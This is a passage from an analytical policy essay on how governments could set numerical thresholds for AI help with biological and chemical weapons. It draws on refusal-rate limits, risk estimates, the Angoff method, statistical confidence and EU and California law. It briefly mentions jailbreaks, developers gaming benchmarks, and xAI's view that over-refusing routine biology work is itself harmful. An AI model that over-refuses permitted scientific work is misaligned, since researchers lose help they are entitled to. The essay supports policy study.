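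The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has tried to make such scenarios more exact. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat that could lead to it. A model short of the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release and monitor it as usual. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger protections and a controlled release. In the red zone, it should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

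The laboratory builds each scenario from the setting, the source of the threat and the capability that makes it possible. In biology, the settings range from a novice working at home to an organisation with hundreds of researchers. Anyone setting a threshold this way must say whom the model would be helping, which affects the choice of test. Experts cited by the laboratory say that help with troubleshooting would matter a lot to novices and small groups, whereas scientific knowledge and reasoning would mainly help people who already have training. A single cut-off on one question set therefore can't work for both groups.

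For cyber attacks, the laboratory set numerical thresholds for its yellow lines. A safety score below 0.6 on one benchmark, or below 0.5 on another, triggers an early warning. None of the models it tested triggered a warning, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that frontier models had crossed the yellow lines. It considers existing benchmarks too unrealistic for judging the red line and wants cybersecurity experts to make that final decision.

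In biology and chemistry, the evaluation could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. A government using coloured zones would get this result often, so its rule should specify what happens then. The simplest answer is to require the yellow-zone protections by default, as Anthropic's policy did for Claude Opus 4.

### One dangerous answer in twenty

Elon Musk's company xAI set a limit on what its models tell users. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) makes a model's release conditional on it answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal biology and chemistry set developed with SecureBio. xAI also lists the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP as benchmarks but sets no limit on a model's score on either. A model of any ability could therefore meet the condition if it refused often enough.

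This is a sensible limit for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because it measures what users can get. But the measured rate depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get an answer. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier edition with the same limit, points out that xAI didn't say whether the rate should hold against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). A fuller version of the critique adds that xAI hadn't said whether it met the limit, and that meeting it would be little evidence of safety.

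Some arithmetic supports the critics. If each attempt at a forbidden question has an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tries 14 times is more likely than not to get an answer. Even if a model refuses every question, the evaluator needs to ask at least 59 to show, with 95% confidence, that its true rate of answering is below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). A limit on the rate also treats a mildly useful answer the same as a disastrous one unless the evaluator grades severity.

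The result of a refusal test also depends on which questions it uses. In May 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 failed to refuse about one in five dangerous prompts on SecureBio's BioTIER, four times the rate that xAI allowed on its own set of questions. The questions were different, so this doesn't show that xAI broke its rule, but a rule about "restricted questions" still needs a definition of that term that outsiders can inspect.

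The limit may not have lasted long. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, gives no maximum rate in either its section on chemical and biological risks or its section on accepting risk. xAI now promises to apply criteria with a margin of security and to reach "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This promise is more flexible than a maximum rate, but it would be much harder to tell whether xAI had broken it.

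### From a trial result to a yearly risk

A probability of harm is the form closest to what a government wants to prevent. Righetti tries to derive one from trial results. The starting point is a hypothetical AI system that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them write attack plans an expert panel would call satisfactory. Leaving out the details for different groups of people, the calculation is

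yearly chance of an epidemic = people able to do it × share who try that year × chance that an attack takes off.

Righetti estimates that such a system would raise the number of people able to do it about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. This chance rises less than the number of able people because most of those newly able belong to groups that are less likely to try. By Righetti's estimate, the added risk amounts to about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

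Righetti's 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were lower, at 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. No laboratory trial could measure some of the inputs, such as the share of graduates who would attempt an attack in a given year, which Righetti doubles.

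If a government set a limit of 1% a year, the AI system would be at the limit by Righetti's median and under it by the reviewers' median. If the government cautiously used the top of the range instead, the world would be over the limit even without the AI system. The government would have to apply the limit to the increase a model causes and specify whose estimate counts.

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute linked a benchmark result directly to the probability of an epidemic. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study, in which the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists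 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Since each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match such a team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. There are good reasons not to conclude from this that the yearly risk is now 1.5%.

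Because the estimate is conditional, it may reflect assumptions beyond the stated condition. An expert told to imagine that AI matches top virologists by early 2026 may also imagine that AI has become much better at everything else. The higher figure would then reflect fast AI progress in general, of which the test score is only one sign.

Later forecasts don't show the jump either. After o3's result was public, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey about Active Site's laboratory trial and again got a median risk estimate of 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of disaster. The median fell to 0.2% once the forecasters learned how little the models had helped novices. This was a different group of forecasters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters didn't think the virology score was enough to multiply the risk by five.

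The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the later survey, a quarter put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Expertise in the subject didn't guarantee accurate forecasts of the trial. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with models to complete the core laboratory tasks, compared with 16% for the generalist forecasters. The actual figure was 5.2%.

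A government could still use such estimates to decide roughly where to set a threshold and to see which assumptions matter most, but applying them to each new model as if they were measurements would be unwise.

### A method from professional examinations

Examiners who license doctors and other professionals also have to set a pass mark for a list of questions, and many use the Angoff method. A panel of judges estimates how often a candidate who is only just good enough to qualify would answer each question correctly. The average of the estimates is the pass mark. If the estimates for three questions are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, the pass mark is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 60%.

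The judges would set a danger threshold by imagining a model that gives an attacker only just enough help to matter. A model would reach the threshold by scoring high enough.

The main advantage is that the line adjusts to the difficulty of the questions. Suppose an evaluator adds two easy questions that a borderline model would answer correctly 90% of the time. The line rises from 60% to (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 5 = 72%. A fixed line of 60% would become easier to cross just because the test had easier questions. This would be useful for tests whose questions change every few months, and judges could estimate how a borderline model would do on the new questions before any model saw them. The judges would also have to write down their reasons, which a cut-off copied from the experts' average doesn't require.

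It isn't clear that anyone has used the method for a benchmark on biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both based their cut-offs on experts' scores, Anthropic for the Virology Capabilities Test and OpenAI for its own troubleshooting questions. Those scores measure what specialists know, but an attacker might need to know much less than that, or much more.

The method transfers imperfectly because medical examiners have met many borderline doctors, while nobody has seen a model known to be borderline dangerous. Models also fail some questions that every student can answer and solve some that stump professors, so judges who picture a person may guess badly. When judges disagree, examiners often let them discuss their estimates and see real results before revising them. Here the panel could look at results from laboratory trials. If ten judges' lines still had a standard deviation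 of ten points, the average would have a standard error of about three points (10/√10), not counting any error in the model's own score.

### When a score crosses the line

Suppose the line is 50% and a model scores 54% on 100 questions. The standard error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

and the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 44% to 64%. The test can't show that the model's true ability is above the line, and it can't show that it is below.

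If the line is 50%, a score from 41% to 59% on 100 questions does not show whether the model has crossed it. A government that required proof of danger before acting would act only at 60% or more, while one that required proof of safety would act at 41% or more. This 19-point gap may matter more than whether the line is at 50% or 55%, so a rule that gives the line without the required confidence is incomplete. With 600 questions the margin falls to about four points, and a score of 54% would be barely enough to show that the model had crossed the line.

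A rule must also combine several tests. For example, five independent tests might each flag a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | over 99.9% | 41% |
| At least two of the five | 99% | 8% |
| All five | 33% | under 0.1% |

The excellent figures here for requiring two alarms assume that the tests are independent. Real tests aren't, so the true figures would be worse. Two virology quizzes, for example, will tend to give the same wrong result for the same model. An official should count a quiz and a laboratory trial as two tests, but two similar quizzes as little more than one.

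### The cost of being wrong

How much confidence to demand depends on what each mistake costs. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs 99 times as much as holding back a safe one, and let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous. Holding it back is the better choice if

99 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above 1%. In general, if the ratio of costs is *R*, the limit is 1 / (1 + *R*).

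Now suppose that one model in ten is dangerous before anyone tests it. A test catches 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of safe ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| Test result | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Cleared | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |

The test catches nine in ten dangerous models, but a model that passes still has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 1% limit. The government would therefore hold back every model whatever the result, and the money spent on testing would be wasted. Raising the sensitivity to 93% would bring the risk for a model that passes just below 1%, and a pass could then lead to release.

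The ratio of the harm from releasing a dangerous model to the harm from withholding a safe one matters just as much. With the original test, the government would release a cleared model if this ratio were below 72 to 1. Officials are unlikely to agree on whether the ratio is 50 or 100, but they should know that their decision depends on it. The ratio is higher if crossing the threshold means stronger safeguards instead of no release, as it did for Claude Opus 4.

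Some developers would choose a very different ratio. xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, argues that a model that refuses routine biological work makes it harder for doctors and monitoring programmes to detect outbreaks. It rates this risk "as equally serious" as the risk of helping a malicious user. If the two harms were given equal weight for a single question, the model should answer unless misuse was more likely than not. That rule can't be right for the most dangerous questions, because a refusal usually delays a scientist's work, while a completed attack could kill thousands. The claim is more plausible if it refers to the total effect of refusals on everyone who works in biology, which a government should count when it sets *R*.

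### Who sets the line in law

The European Union has the most developed rules. Under its AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risks have legal duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Companies can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

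Under the Code, the company writes the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can judge whether it has done so properly. The Code sets no score for biology or chemistry. xAI's framework of June 2026, which borrows the Code's terms, shows that a framework in this style may contain few numerical commitments. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text, based mainly on the Code, to help developers write their own frameworks. An earlier draft (METR, 2025) describes the chemical and biological danger partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", again without giving a number for "significantly".

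In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to stating a numerical threshold. The act, as quoted in xAI's 2025 framework, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

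These numbers describe the harm but not how likely it must be, and the law doesn't say what test result would indicate "expert-level" help. Large developers set their own thresholds in a framework they must publish. Anthropic praises the law for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures. Other states are also passing AI laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while the Trump administration tries to remove regulation it considers burdensome.

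A company that violates its own framework in California can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to promise only an overall judgement, because that promise is almost impossible to break, whereas an investigator could check a promise that a model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The same review assessed 12 companies' frameworks and scored every one below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Those scores are unlikely to improve under laws that fine companies for breaking their promises but don't require the promises to be precise.

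Official and private definitions also differ in how much harm they require. California's threshold is 50 casualties, and the Forecasting Research Institute's is 100,000 deaths. RAND (2026) discusses a biosecurity strategy aimed at events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, or about 70 million deaths by its count. A chemical attack could easily count as catastrophic under California's definition but be far too small for the strategy RAND discusses. A government that wants one threshold for both kinds of weapon has to decide how much harm counts before it chooses any test.

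### Federal proposals and the objections to a fixed line

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint of the same name for a federal framework. OpenAI published the blueprint on 2 June this year, a day after a White House executive order on AI innovation and security. At about the same time, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, from opposite parties, put forward a draft of the Great American AI Act. Whichever approach Congress takes, a federal threshold would need a body that sets the line, updates it and can act when a model crosses it. The American testing centre currently has no such power.

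Other proposals address models as one part of a wider defence. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August, covers general-purpose AI models under prevention, alongside biological data, specialised design tools and DNA order screening. Further chapters cover detecting an outbreak, identifying who caused it, and responding. RAND similarly proposes nine layers of protection because an attacker might get around any one of them.

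The danger threshold should depend on what other safeguards are in place. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if there were also protections against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers. The same model is less dangerous in a country that screens DNA orders, so a government could defend a higher threshold once screening worked, but would have to lower it if screening lapsed.

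One objection is that a fixed threshold would hinder innovation by depriving scientists of useful models and slowing a country down relative to its rivals. This objection is strongest against a rule that bans release. A rule that requires safeguards and gives vetted scientists wider access would hinder innovation much less, though the vetting has to be quick enough for an ordinary university laboratory to complete.

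Companies may also game a threshold by tuning a model to the test or by releasing a series of versions that each score just below the cut-off. Graded duties, like those of the Shanghai laboratory's zones, reduce the benefit of scoring just below a threshold because they change a company's obligations less at each step than a single cut-off would. A rule could also pair two of the five forms, so that a developer would have to manipulate two different tests to get around it. For example, a model that scores above a certain level with its safeguards off could be required to stay below a certain rate of dangerous answers with them on.

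The hardest objection to answer is false precision. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted pointed to uncertain biological data, differences between places and environments, and the role of tacit knowledge, which make uplift hard to quantify and credible baselines hard to set. A legal limit of 50% would look scientific but rest on judgements that reasonable specialists dispute.

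But a vague rule relies on the same judgements and makes them harder to find. An official who decides that a model gives "significant" help has also chosen a cut-off, and may choose a different one for the next company. It is more honest to publish the number with its margin of error, the assumed costs and the names of the people who chose it. The number should also expire, perhaps after a year, unless a panel renews it. Most of the institute's forecasters predicted that a result o3 had already achieved would come after 2030, so a cut-off based on their forecasts would have been out of date when it took effect.
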